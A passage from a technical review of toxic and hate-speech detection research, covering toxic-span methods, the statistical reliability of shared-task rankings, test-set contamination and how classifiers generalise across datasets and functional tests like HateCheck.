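GPT-4o marked too much, and the other two language models marked too little. These errors seem to come at least partly from uncertainty about how much to mark, which SpanBERT could learn from the training posts. A prompt can explain what toxicity is, but it can't as easily convey when these particular students would mark one word and when they would mark the whole sentence. Most of the models, including SpanBERT, did much better when the whole sentence was the correct answer.

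Adding similar examples from the training data to the prompt helped. One example improved the Llama models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed two, but no language model scored higher than SpanBERT. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.33 to 0.54 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.65 to 0.59.

On the Chinese competition data, the gap was much wider. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 15.6 for GPT-4o and 35.4 for the plain fine-tuned Qwen model. Qwen is also a language model, so the result shows the value of training on the task's own labels more than any advantage of older models. Exact matching on four elements also heavily penalises a model whose answers don't follow the annotators' habits.

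The language models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning helped then, but they can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still need it.

### ToxiTrace: a language model as a teacher

A language model can also prepare training data for a smaller model, which then works without it. In ToxiTrace, Li and colleagues use this approach to make a Chinese toxicity classifier highlight the words behind its own verdict:

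1. They fine-tune RoBERTa on posts labelled only toxic or not toxic.
2. For each character, they calculate a *saliency*, which measures how strongly the character affects the predicted probability.
3. A program looks for stretches of high saliency and passes them, along with the post, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as clues. Gemini corrects the boundaries and adds phrases that the classifier missed.
4. They train RoBERTa further, penalising it when characters inside Gemini's spans don't affect the verdict clearly more than those outside.
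5. In use, RoBERTa classifies the post, and the program from step 3 extracts the spans. Gemini is no longer involved.

The program in step 3 starts a span where saliency is above the post's average and rises unusually steeply, and ends it after a steep fall. Suppose seven characters have saliencies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The program marks the third, fourth and fifth characters as one span. The usual method marks a fixed share of characters, for example the most salient 15%, and would mark only the fourth. A single Chinese character often has no clear meaning, so it is hard to read as a span.

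Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,533 toxic Chinese posts with marked spans.

| Method | Character F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, most salient 15% of characters | 0.430 | 2 minutes |
| RoBERTa, continuous spans | 0.552 | 2 minutes |
| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace | 0.776 | 2 minutes |
| Tagger trained on spans from a language model | 0.531 | 1 minute |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.747 | 15 minutes |
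| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.797 | about 90 minutes |

The small model came within about two points of its teacher and was far faster. Gemini's corrections account for only part of the improvement. On a second measure, which counts a span as found if more than half of it overlaps, ordinary RoBERTa scored 0.651, training on the classifier's uncorrected spans scored 0.720, and the full method scored 0.779. The tagger's low score is harder to interpret because it was also trained on a language model's spans. It missed about 60% of the toxic characters, so it may not have been a strong tagger.

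ToxiTrace takes its highlights from the classifier itself, rather than from a separate tagger as recommended in 2021. Hiding the highlighted text lowered the classifier's confidence more than hiding ordinary RoBERTa's highlights did, while hiding random characters slightly raised it. This suggests that the highlights reflect reasonably well what the classifier relies on.

However, the method's toxic spans differ from those of the 2021 task. One example in the prompt is a post saying that many taxi drivers in Xiamen come from Henan and Jiangxi and are all pretty ruthless. The sample answer puts the targets and the insult in one list: "Henan people", "Jiangxi people" and "pretty ruthless". TBO lists targets and insults separately, and the 2021 raters mostly marked just the insult. Gemini is also told that every post contains a harmful phrase, so it has no way to answer that there is nothing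 to mark.

### Datasets now outnumber competitions

Span annotation now comes mainly from stand-alone datasets rather than competitions. ViHOS, TBO, TRuST, ToxiREX and the Urdu data all appeared with a paper and a few baseline results instead of a ranking. The CCL task is the main exception, though its dataset came out before the competition. The trend continued in August 2026 with *VARM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for structured reasoning about abusive Chinese posts.

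Without a competition, a dataset's creators usually choose and run the first systems. Hoang and colleagues tested six models on the Vietnamese data, and Atil and colleagues tested 13 methods on TRuST. A low score in such a paper can mean that the task is hard or that nobody has worked on it for long. Teams in the 2021 competition beat the baselines supplied with the data by about five points within months. The best scores for TBO and Urdu haven't been challenged in a comparable way, so they are weak evidence of how well a determined team could do.

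## When does a higher rank mean a better system?

A competition ranks systems by their scores on one sample of posts. Another sample of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores, and perhaps a different order. A higher rank is good evidence of a better system only if the lead is larger than such chance differences.

### Sampling error

The size of these chance differences depends mainly on the number of test posts. If a system labels a share p of n posts correctly, the standard error of that share is

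√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a system that is right about 85% of the time, the standard error of accuracy on the 860 test tweets of OffensEval 2019 is 1.2 percentage points. On about 95% of samples of that size, the system would score within 2.4 points of its long-run accuracy. Macro-F1 varies a little more, because half of it is the F1 for the offensive class, which has only 240 tweets. The teams in second to sixth place were within one point (0.815 to 0.806), so their order could easily have been different.

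The table gives rough standard errors for the leading systems in four contests, calculated from plausible numbers of errors.

| Test | Posts | Standard error of a leading score, in points | Winner's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019, level A | 860 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| OffensEval 2020, English level A | about 3,900 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| OffensEval 2020, Danish | 329 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Toxic spans, 2021 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

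The 2020 English test was more than four times as large as the previous one, but the scores were much closer. The top 59 of 81 teams scored within two points of each other. A two-point lead on that test is probably more than luck, but the winner led the second team by the equivalent of about two tweets.

The Danish test has 41 offensive comments, so each one changes a system's recall by 2.4 points. The winner's lead there is equivalent to getting about one more comment right. In Arabic, the first two teams were 0.01 points apart, which is less than the score usually changes when one answer changes.

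The top scores in the span ranking were just as close together. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that scores above the median had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, about the same as the sampling error of a single score.

### Comparing two systems on the same posts

The standard error of a single score overstates the role of chance in comparing two systems, because all the teams label the same posts. If a test happens to have many easy tweets, every system benefits. Only the posts that two systems label differently affect their order.

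Suppose system A is right and system B wrong on 35 of 860 tweets, while B is right and A wrong on 25. A leads by ten tweets, or 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √60 / 860, or 0.9 points. It would be 1.7 points if the systems had labelled different tweets. Even with the smaller error, the lead is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Macro-F1 and character F1 have no such simple formula, but a method called the paired bootstrap works for any score. Nava-Muñoz, Graff Guerrero and Escalante (2023), in *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme*, applied it to ten systems from MeOffendEs, a 2021 contest on offensive tweets in Mexican Spanish:

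1. Draw 2,182 tweets at random from the 2,182 in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some tweets come up several times and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on this sample and note the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the interval that covers 95% of the differences. If it includes zero, the test does not establish which system is better.

The best system had an F1 of 0.715 for the offensive class, 1.28 points more than the second. The interval for the lead ran from −1.28 to 3.85 points. The researchers also calculated a p-value, the probability of a lead this large if the first system were really no better. They used the share of resampled leads that were more than twice the observed one. The resampled leads centre on 1.28, so one above 2.56 is as likely as a lead above 1.28 would be if there were no real difference. The p-value was 17%, well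 above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

The third system scored 3.07 points below the first, which is a borderline difference. The p-value is 2.9% when testing whether the first system is better, and 5.8% when testing whether the two differ in either direction.

Separate error bars for each system would have been misleading. The intervals for the first system (0.686 to 0.744) and the fourth (0.648 to 0.710) overlap, and the paper states that an overlap is enough to conclude that two systems don't differ significantly. Its paired results contradict this, because they show the first system leading the fourth by between 0.9 and 6.4 points.

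Ranking systems also involves many comparisons. If a winner is no better than 30 rivals, testing it against each of them at the 5% limit will wrongly show it to be better than one or two of them on average. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of comparisons. In *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024) counted how many systems they could not distinguish from the winner, with and without the correction. Four of the contests they analysed concerned abusive language.

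| Contest | Test posts | Systems | Tied with winner | Tied after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETOXIS 2021, toxic comments | 891 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| MeOffendEs 2021, offensive tweets | 2,182 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| MEX-A3T 2019, aggressive tweets | 3,156 | 25 | 3 | 7 |
| EXIST 2021, sexist posts | 4,368 | 31 | 4 | 9 |

DETOXIS had the smallest test set but the clearest winner, while EXIST had the largest test set and the most ties. Test size therefore isn't enough to judge a ranking, because even a large test set can be too small to separate nearly equal systems. A tie also doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, prefers intervals to significance tests because they draw attention to the size of the difference. In the MeOffendEs example, the interval includes a real lead of more than three points,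 a possibility that reporting only "not significant" would hide.

The organisers' reports on OffensEval 2019, OffensEval 2020 and the toxic spans task rank the teams by score, without significance tests in the main text. The organisers had every team's predictions, which are all a paired bootstrap requires. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues have since published a free program, CompStats, that does the calculation. *Competitions in AI* (2023) goes further and proposes rerunning the contest on 10,000 resampled test sets to give every score an interval.

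### Luck in training

A bootstrap test compares two files of predictions, which is not quite the same as comparing two methods. Fine-tuning usually starts with random values in the added output layer and takes the training posts in random order, so the same program can produce a slightly different detector each time.

A method that is worse on average can still rank higher by chance. Suppose one method scores 0.806, 0.814 and 0.822 in three training runs, and another scores 0.803, 0.811 and 0.819. If each team submits one run at random, the second method will finish ahead in three of the nine possible pairings. The reports on the three competitions don't compare repeated runs of the ranked systems, so readers can't tell how much of a lead is due to variation between runs. The team that won the English contest in 2020 reduced the effect of this variation on its own result by taking a vote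 among ten versions of its model.

The Danish organisers worried about relying on a single division of the data. According to *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, they encouraged teams to use cross-validation, which means training the system several times and checking it on a different part of the training data each time. The Danish winner did this with ten parts to choose its settings. The official ranking still depended on one test of 329 comments.

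### Repeated submissions

A test gives a fair estimate of a system's performance only if nobody has used it to choose between versions of that system. When a team submits several versions, sees their scores and keeps the best, it selects partly for luck on those particular posts, and the gain from luck disappears on new posts.

Suppose a team has 15 equally good versions of its system, and any two of them get different results on 5% of 2,000 test posts. By chance alone, the best version will score about 0.6 points above the average of all 15. With 100 versions, the expected gain is about 0.9 points. In the span competition, a gain of 0.6 points would have moved the team in 16th place up to ninth.

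Fifteen versions is realistic for that competition, which received 1,449 submissions, of which 1,385 were valid, or about 15 for each of the 91 ranked teams. The number of submissions fell over the three weeks as the organisers cut the daily limit from ten to five and then to one, but the best score of the day kept rising and peaked on the last day.

One innocent explanation for that pattern is that teams had more time to improve their systems. Several participants also combined their systems and finished second together. If the scores had depended only on the number of random attempts, the daily best should have fallen as fewer submissions came in. But teams could use what they had learned from earlier scores, so a submission on the last day could still benefit from weeks of selection.

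A second test set, used only for the final ranking, would have helped to distinguish improvement from fitting to the first test set. Kaggle's 2012 insult contest had one, and scores on it were clearly lower than on the public leaderboard, though poor labels may explain some of the drop. GermEval 2018 limited the problem more simply by allowing only three submissions per team.

### Undescribed systems and faulty files

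A rank is also hard to interpret if nobody knows how the system worked. Only 50 of the 115 teams in OffensEval 2019, 70 of 145 in 2020 and 36 of 91 in the span task described their systems in a paper. Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked the teams that had not written a paper why, and found that the vast majority were students who had run out of time. Most of these teams scored below the median, but one came fourth with a combination of RoBERTa models.

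Missing papers make it harder to judge a method by its results. If twenty teams try the same method and only the successful half write about it, the method will look more reliable than it is. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also point out that a team could enter twice to get around the submission limit and then describe neither entry, though they don't report that any team did this.

Some of the lowest scores don't measure how well the method works, because the team submitted a faulty file. One team marking toxic spans scored 7.33 out of 100, lower than random marking, because its predictions were in the wrong order. In the right order, they would have scored about 54.

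In the 2020 English contest, the last-placed team had a macro-F1 of 0.0728, and the organisers suspected that it had swapped the two labels. A typical BERT system that year found 98% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, and it would have scored 0.074 with its labels swapped. The team had therefore probably built an ordinary system that would have scored about 0.91 with the correct labels. The last-placed team in 2019 may have made the same mistake, since its score of 0.171 was below the 0.22 that a system would get by labelling every tweet offensive.

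### Public test labels in training data

Organisers often publish the test answers after a contest, as Zampieri and colleagues did with OLID. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) notes that the 860 test tweets from 2019 were available to the 2020 teams. Training on them was legitimate for the new contest, but it makes a system's score on the old test meaningless.

A language model can end up in the same position by accident. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, which may include a copy of the dataset. The model can then learn that a particular tweet goes with the label "OFF" and later reproduce that label instead of classifying the tweet by its content. Researchers call this contamination. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), it ranges from exposure to information about a task to exposure to the test examples with their labels. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination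 on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which contamination raised scores more for larger models and for models that had seen the examples more often.

Contamination is hard to rule out. The usual check searches the training text for long word sequences from the test, such as the 13-word sequences used for GPT-3. Outsiders rarely have the training text, and the check misses paraphrases and translations. It also misses short tweets. "He is so generous with his offers" has only seven words, so a search for 13 matching words can't find it.

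*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents a way to test whether a model was trained on a dataset without access to the training text. The order of the examples in a dataset is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the published file should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If it clearly does, it was probably trained on the file. A negative result is less informative, because the model could have been trained on the tweets in some other order.

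This problem affects the 2023 comparison in which Zampieri and colleagues ran six language models on the old OffensEval tests. All six models came out after the 2019 answers were public, while the original teams had not seen them. Flan-T5's good results could therefore be partly due to contamination. But access to the public answers does not guarantee a high score, since RedPajama did worse on both tests than a system that labels everything inoffensive.

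*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) calls for measuring contamination separately for every benchmark. Organisers can also keep the answers private, as the makers of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, did. Outsiders then can't check the labels. Researchers found many of the mistakes in the toxic spans data only because the organisers had published the answers.

### Proposals for running shared tasks

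*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey that is the fullest study of how researchers want shared tasks to work. It analyses 167 responses, mostly from people who had taken part in at least one shared task. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, so they may have had stronger opinions than the average participant.

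Of the former participants, 70% tended to report positive results rather than negative ones, and 66% tended to tune their systems to the contest's score rather than to real-world use. Some defended this by saying the point of entering was to do well. Most (81%) also thought well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage. If they are right, a higher rank may sometimes reflect more computing power or staff rather than a better idea.

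Most respondents (83%) strongly agreed that organisers should publish the data afterwards, but in their comments they disagreed about whether to include the test set. One respondent praised an arrangement that would avoid part of this conflict. Participants upload their program to a remote machine, which runs it on a test set they never see. This keeps the posts private and gives the organisers a working copy of each system.

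Parra Escartín and colleagues turned the responses into a checklist for organisers. It asks, among other things, whether:

- organisers and annotators may compete
- teams must describe their systems and release their code
- low-ranked teams may remain anonymous
- the organisers have announced the scoring method from the start

Anonymity seems a good compromise, because it spares a team embarrassment without removing its result. Publishing only the best scores, another item on the checklist, would hide the failures that many respondents wanted to read about. The checklist also has no item on significance tests, repeated training runs or the number of submissions, so organisers could follow all of it and still publish a ranking whose order is mostly luck.

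### What a ranking can still show

A ranking can show which family of methods is better even if it can't put individual teams in the right order. In 2019, about 8% of the 104 entries at level A used BERT, according to the descriptions the organisers had. If the method had made no difference, about one of the top ten would have used it, but seven did. Some teams that didn't describe their methods may also have used BERT, but even if 30 of the 104 entries had, seven or more would reach the top ten by chance less than 1% of the time.

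Strong teams may also have been quicker to adopt a new method, so the ranking alone does not prove that BERT was the cause. SOLID provides a better comparison, with four models trained on the same OLID tweets. BERT beat the other three by more than 12 points on the 2019 test, many times the sampling error. But the organisers' CNN came within two points of BERT, so its advantage over a well-built older system was much less certain.

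Ranking high on several separate tests is good evidence that a team's system is better than most. Galileo came third, third, second, second and first in the five languages of OffensEval 2020. Most of those places depended on small margins, but a mediocre system would be very unlikely to place that high in all five languages by chance. These results are stronger evidence for Galileo's multilingual approach than a single win by 0.06 points would be.

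## Do high-scoring systems work on other data?

In most competitions, the organisers take the training and test posts from the same collection. But on a platform that installs a detector, users discuss different topics in different words, and a much smaller share of their posts is abusive than in a competition test. When researchers test systems on data from other sources, scores usually fall a long way. In one competition, scores fell even on the competition's own data.

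### HatEval 2019

HatEval ran at SemEval in the same year as the first OffensEval. Systems had to find hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) reports 69 submissions to the English yes/no task. The winner reached a macro-F1 of 0.651, the runner-up 0.571 and the third team 0.535. Only 49% of the submissions beat the organisers' baseline of 0.451, which came from a simple model based on word counts.

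The teams had reason to expect higher test scores. They had about 9,000 English tweets for training and another 1,000 "development" tweets for checking their systems before the test. Two teams published scores from both their pre-test checks and the test. For the checks, *LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Bauwelinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) used cross-validation on all 10,000 tweets, while *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Perelló, Tomás and colleagues, 2019) used the development tweets.

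| System | Macro-F1 before the test | Macro-F1 on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bauwelinck and colleagues, English | 0.762 | 0.425 |
| Perelló and colleagues, English, all features | 0.720 | 0.481 |
| Perelló and colleagues, English, word embeddings only | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| Perelló and colleagues, Spanish, all features | 0.779 | 0.722 |

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. A system that relies on them can get some information from a word that wasn't in its training data, which a system that counts words cannot do. Among Perelló and colleagues' English systems, the one that used only embeddings scored lowest before the test but highest on the test itself, where it would have placed third in the shared task.

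The winner's results show a similar reversal, since its development scores were poor. In *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Indurthi, Syed and colleagues (2019) tried 24 combinations of embeddings and classifiers. They won with a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two classes, applied to embeddings of whole sentences. On the development tweets, that combination had an accuracy of 57.1% and an F1 of 0.415, while another reached 71.2% accuracy. If the F1 is weighted, the winner's scores are exactly what a system gets by labelling every tweet harmless. Such a system couldn't have scored 0.651 on the test, so the team probably trained the submitted version differently.

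The winner led by eight points, about nine times the standard error of a single score on 2,971 test tweets, so luck in the choice of test tweets can't explain the lead. But the lead comes from one unusual test, so it is weak evidence that the method is better in general.

### Why the English scores fell

Basile and colleagues collected most of their tweets between July and September 2018. The main exception was the training tweets about women, most of which came from two earlier competitions on misogyny. In English, 65% of the hateful training tweets about women attacked a particular person, compared with 81% of those in the test set.

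The organisers followed the accounts of likely victims and known haters, and also searched for keywords. The most frequent keywords in the English data were "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "bitch", "hoe" and "women". Many people use "bitch" and "hoe" in jokes with friends. If these two words were a better sign of hate in the older tweets than in the new ones, a system that had learned to rely on them would flag too many of the new tweets.

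The errors fit this explanation. The three best English systems all got the same 569 test tweets wrong, and 507 of these were harmless tweets they had flagged. In one of these, the writer's mother shows off her new shoes and cheerfully calls herself a "Bitch". The organisers' baseline was right 49% of the time, while labelling every tweet harmless would have been right 58% of the time.

Perelló and colleagues suggest another cause. Of the distinct words in the development tweets, 64.8% also appeared in the training tweets, compared with 54.8% of those in the test tweets. Part of that gap is due to size, because the test set has three times as many tweets as the development set and larger samples contain more rare words.

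None of these explanations accounts for Spanish, where the scores of Perelló and colleagues fell by less than six points. The organisers say that tweets about women came from earlier competitions and don't limit this to English, so an older source can't be enough by itself to cause a large drop in scores.

Bauwelinck and colleagues' system missed most hateful tweets, whereas the others flagged too many tweets as hateful. It found only 6.8% of the hateful tweets in the test, compared with about 69% in cross-validation. (Their paper gives 74.3% for cross-validation, but its figures fit the class sizes only if the precision and recall columns are swapped.) The system missed tweets containing several crude insults to women, words that other systems flagged too readily. The researchers could not tell why it missed most of these tweets, and a technical fault may have contributed.

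### How the share of hateful posts changes precision

About 10% of the tweets that the HatEval organisers annotated were hateful. They then raised the share to about 42% in the released data, so that systems would have enough hateful examples to learn from. This makes precision look much better than it would be on the original mix:

precision = recall × share / (recall × share + false alarms × (1 − share))

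In cross-validation, Bauwelinck and colleagues' system had a recall of 69.2% and flagged 17.4% of the harmless tweets. The table applies those rates to 1,000 tweets. "Share" is the proportion of tweets that are hateful, and "false alarms" is the proportion of harmless tweets that the system flags.

| Hateful tweets per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 (HatEval's released data) | 291 | 101 | 74% |
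| 100 (all annotated tweets) | 69 | 157 | 31% |
| 30 | 21 | 169 | 11% |

The system is equally good in all three rows, but three in four of its flags are right in the first row and fewer than one in three in the second. Even the second row overstates how often flags would be right on ordinary tweets, because the organisers had searched for hateful tweets when collecting the data. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, and hate speech is only part of abuse.

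HatEval's three leading systems would have done worse than this. All three flagged the same 507 harmless tweets, about 29% of the harmless tweets in the test. If the harmless tweets in the original mix were similar, each system would have wrongly flagged at least 260 of every 900 harmless tweets. Even with perfect recall, its precision would have been no higher than 28%. A platform can raise the score needed to flag a post, but it then misses more hate.

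### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wiegand and colleagues made the most systematic early comparison. They merged the labels in six English datasets into "abusive" and "not abusive" and trained a FastText classifier on each dataset. They tested each classifier on its own dataset, by cross-validation, and on the other five. They also roughly measured how explicit the abuse was by counting how many of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words.

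| Test data | Abusive posts with a listed word | F1, trained on the same data | F1, best of the other five | F1, average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Kaggle) | 77% | 0.882 | 0.847 | 0.684 |
| Tweets, nearly random | 76% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.683 |
| Mixed sources, nearly random | 65% | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.623 |
| Mixed sources, selected | 51% | 0.718 | 0.661 | 0.615 |
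| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 44% | 0.805 | 0.648 | 0.616 |
| Facebook comments (TRAC) | 33% | 0.704 | 0.625 | 0.585 |

On average, classifiers trained on another dataset scored 10 to 21 points lower. But the first two rows show that a large drop isn't inevitable. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored less than two points lower on nearly random tweets than one trained on the tweets themselves, although the two sites have little in common. Both datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, and their creators started from random samples.

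The classifier scored 0.805 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets when it was trained on the same dataset, but no higher than 0.648 when it was trained on others. The high score is surprising because less than half of the abusive tweets contain a listed word, which should make them hard to classify. Waseem and Hovy had searched for topics that attract abuse, including the role of women in sport. As a result, the words most typical of their abusive tweets include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In the nearly random tweets, the words most typical of abuse are almost all swear words and insults.

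To check what the classifier had learned, Wiegand and colleagues gave it 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It classified 70% of them as abusive, when at most 5% were. They then deleted 25 such topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.747. They took these 25 from only the 100 most typical words, so the full effect of topic is probably larger.

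The size of the training sets, which ranged from about 1,500 posts to more than 300,000, doesn't explain the pattern. Training on the smallest set, the nearly random one from mixed sources, gave an average score of 0.656 on the other five datasets, while training on Waseem and Hovy's 16,000 tweets gave 0.584.

The same dataset also takes more than 70% of its sexist tweets from two accounts and 99% of its racist tweets from a single account. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising who wrote the tweets. GermEval's rule against including the same user in both training and test data was meant to prevent this.

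Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, repeated two published experiments that had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and found a mistake in each. One team had learned its word embeddings from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated the hateful tweets so that each appeared three times before splitting the data, which meant the classifier was tested on some tweets it had been trained on. With 15% of the data in the test set, the chance that a hateful tweet had copies in both the training and test sets was 1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³, or 38%.

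Arango and colleagues corrected the mistakes and then made the test harder in steps.

| Macro-F1 | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| As published (replicated) | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Mistakes corrected | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No user in both training and test | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Tested on HatEval's tweets | 0.475 | 0.472 |

(The first two rows have three classes and the last two have two, so the fall is not strictly like for like.)

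Both systems found only about 13% of the hateful tweets in HatEval. A system that flagged nothing would score 0.37 on this data, so most of the two systems' apparent skill did not carry over to it.

The researchers then tried to repair the training data. They capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. On HatEval's tweets, the F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for the first system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the second. They present this as evidence that a better spread of users helps. The gain is smaller than it looks, because 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, and a system that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 0.59 for that class. Macro-F1, which also counts the harmless tweets, rose by only four and seven points. The repair also raised the share of hateful tweets in training from 32% to 42%, which alone would make a system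 flag more. These results are therefore weak evidence for this repair, though the evidence against the old dataset is strong.

In a larger study, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models…*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) standardised the labels of nine English datasets and analysed 1,698 classifiers, from support vector machines to BERT. They then trained a model that used the properties of a classifier and its data to predict how well it would do on other datasets. A classifier had to score well on its own dataset to do well on others, but that was not enough. Its performance also depended on the labels and on the share of unfamiliar words in the new data. Classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts did better on other datasets than those trained on "hate speech". A plausible reason is that the broader categories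 contain more of the explicit abuse that most datasets share.

One remedy for a narrow dataset is to train on several. Ruiter, Rahman and Klakow (2019) tried this for the first HASOC competition in *LSV-UdS at HASOC 2019*, using BERT and cross-validation on the official data. Adding nearly 160,000 Wikipedia comments to the English training data raised macro-F1 on the yes/no task from 0.64 to 0.66. Adding the much smaller GermEval dataset to the German training data raised it from 0.61 to 0.67, probably because GermEval defined the classes similarly and supplied offensive examples, which the German data lacked. No outside dataset improved macro-F1 for the finer labels (hate, offensive, profane). Ruiter and colleagues conclude that the datasets' definitions are incompatible, so examples from one add noise to another.

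### HateCheck and its successors

A score on a second dataset can show that a system fails there, but not what kinds of sentences it gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) looked for specific weaknesses using functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work against online hate, then wrote 29 tests. Eighteen cover different kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

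The researchers wrote most of the 3,728 cases from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators labelled each case and reached a kappa of 0.93, far above the usual figures for real posts. Agreement was high partly because the researchers avoided subjects on which people disagree, such as humour, and removed cases where two or more annotators rejected the intended label.

They tested two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases that three of the systems got right.

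| What the cases contain | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate ("I hate…" a group) | hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 |
| Hate with digits for letters ("sh1t") | hateful | 48 | 44 | 68 |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 21 | 59 | 84 |
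| Slurs reclaimed by the targeted group | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| Negated hate ("No…" group "deserves to die") | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 |

All three systems handled swearing but not sentences that negate a hateful phrase. Perspective performed best overall but worst on negation, so a site that relied on it would have blocked many of the people who respond to hate. SiftNinja made the opposite error, missing 91% of the hateful cases.

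The two BERT models had almost the same macro-F1 on test tweets from their own datasets, 0.708 and 0.703, but one wrongly flagged 79% of the neutral sentences about a group and the other 41%. They had the same architecture, so the difference must come mainly from the training tweets. The training tweets also affected which groups' abuse the models missed.

Training data can help as well as harm. The reclaimed slurs include 15 harmless cases with "bitch", and the two BERT models got 100% and 93% of them right. The same word appears to have caused errors in many systems at HatEval, so the technology of the time could have avoided those errors.

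The overall accuracy on HateCheck is less useful than the separate results. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a system that flagged everything would beat both BERT models, which got 63% and 60% right. Only about 5% of the training tweets were hateful, so the researchers gave those tweets extra weight, which probably made both models flag more harmless sentences.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a system lacks one weakness. The test cases average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so a system could pass them all and still fail on real posts. The results also don't measure how often each error would happen in use, since negated hate, for example, may be rare on a given site. HateCheck can therefore complement a test on real posts but not replace it.

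Others have extended the suite to more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It omits the test for reclaimed slurs, one of the most revealing, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used this multilingual suite to test a language model and gives its size as 36,582 cases. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds Southeast Asian languages for which little labelled data exists. It also pairs hate with harmless text that resembles it, such as quotations, denunciations and swear words used only for emphasis.

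Writing test cases by hand is slow, and templates make them repetitive. For *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a language model wrote new cases from the description of each test, sometimes with an example from the original HateCheck. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checked whether each case fitted the description. This produces more varied sentences, but the second model can miss cases with the wrong label.

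*Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (Kim, 2025) corrected errors in HateCheck and relabelled its cases as hateful, offensive or clean. HateCheck originally labelled abuse of an individual ("You make me sick") as non-hateful. A detector of offensive language should flag such abuse, so a low score on HateCheck may only mean that the detector follows a different definition.

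### Toxic spans in another domain

This problem is worse for span systems. In the comparison described earlier, Schouten and colleagues also trained taggers, word lists and rationale methods on the 2021 competition data and tested them on HateXplain, and vice versa. The table gives the character F1 on toxic posts.

| Method | 2021 test, trained on 2021 data | 2021 test, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain test, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain test, trained on 2021 data |
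|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 0.644 | 0.257 | 0.749 | 0.427 |
| List built from training spans | 0.598 | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.246 |
| Best rationale method | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.540 | 0.390 |
| Published list, extended version | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Marks nothing | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The published list needs no training spans, so it isn't fitted to either dataset, and it scored higher than BERT in both directions. On the 2021 test, BERT trained on HateXplain scored only six points higher than a system that marks nothing, and the list built from HateXplain's spans scored lower than that system. That list had come second on HateXplain, so its score there reflected that dataset's vocabulary rather than toxic words in general.

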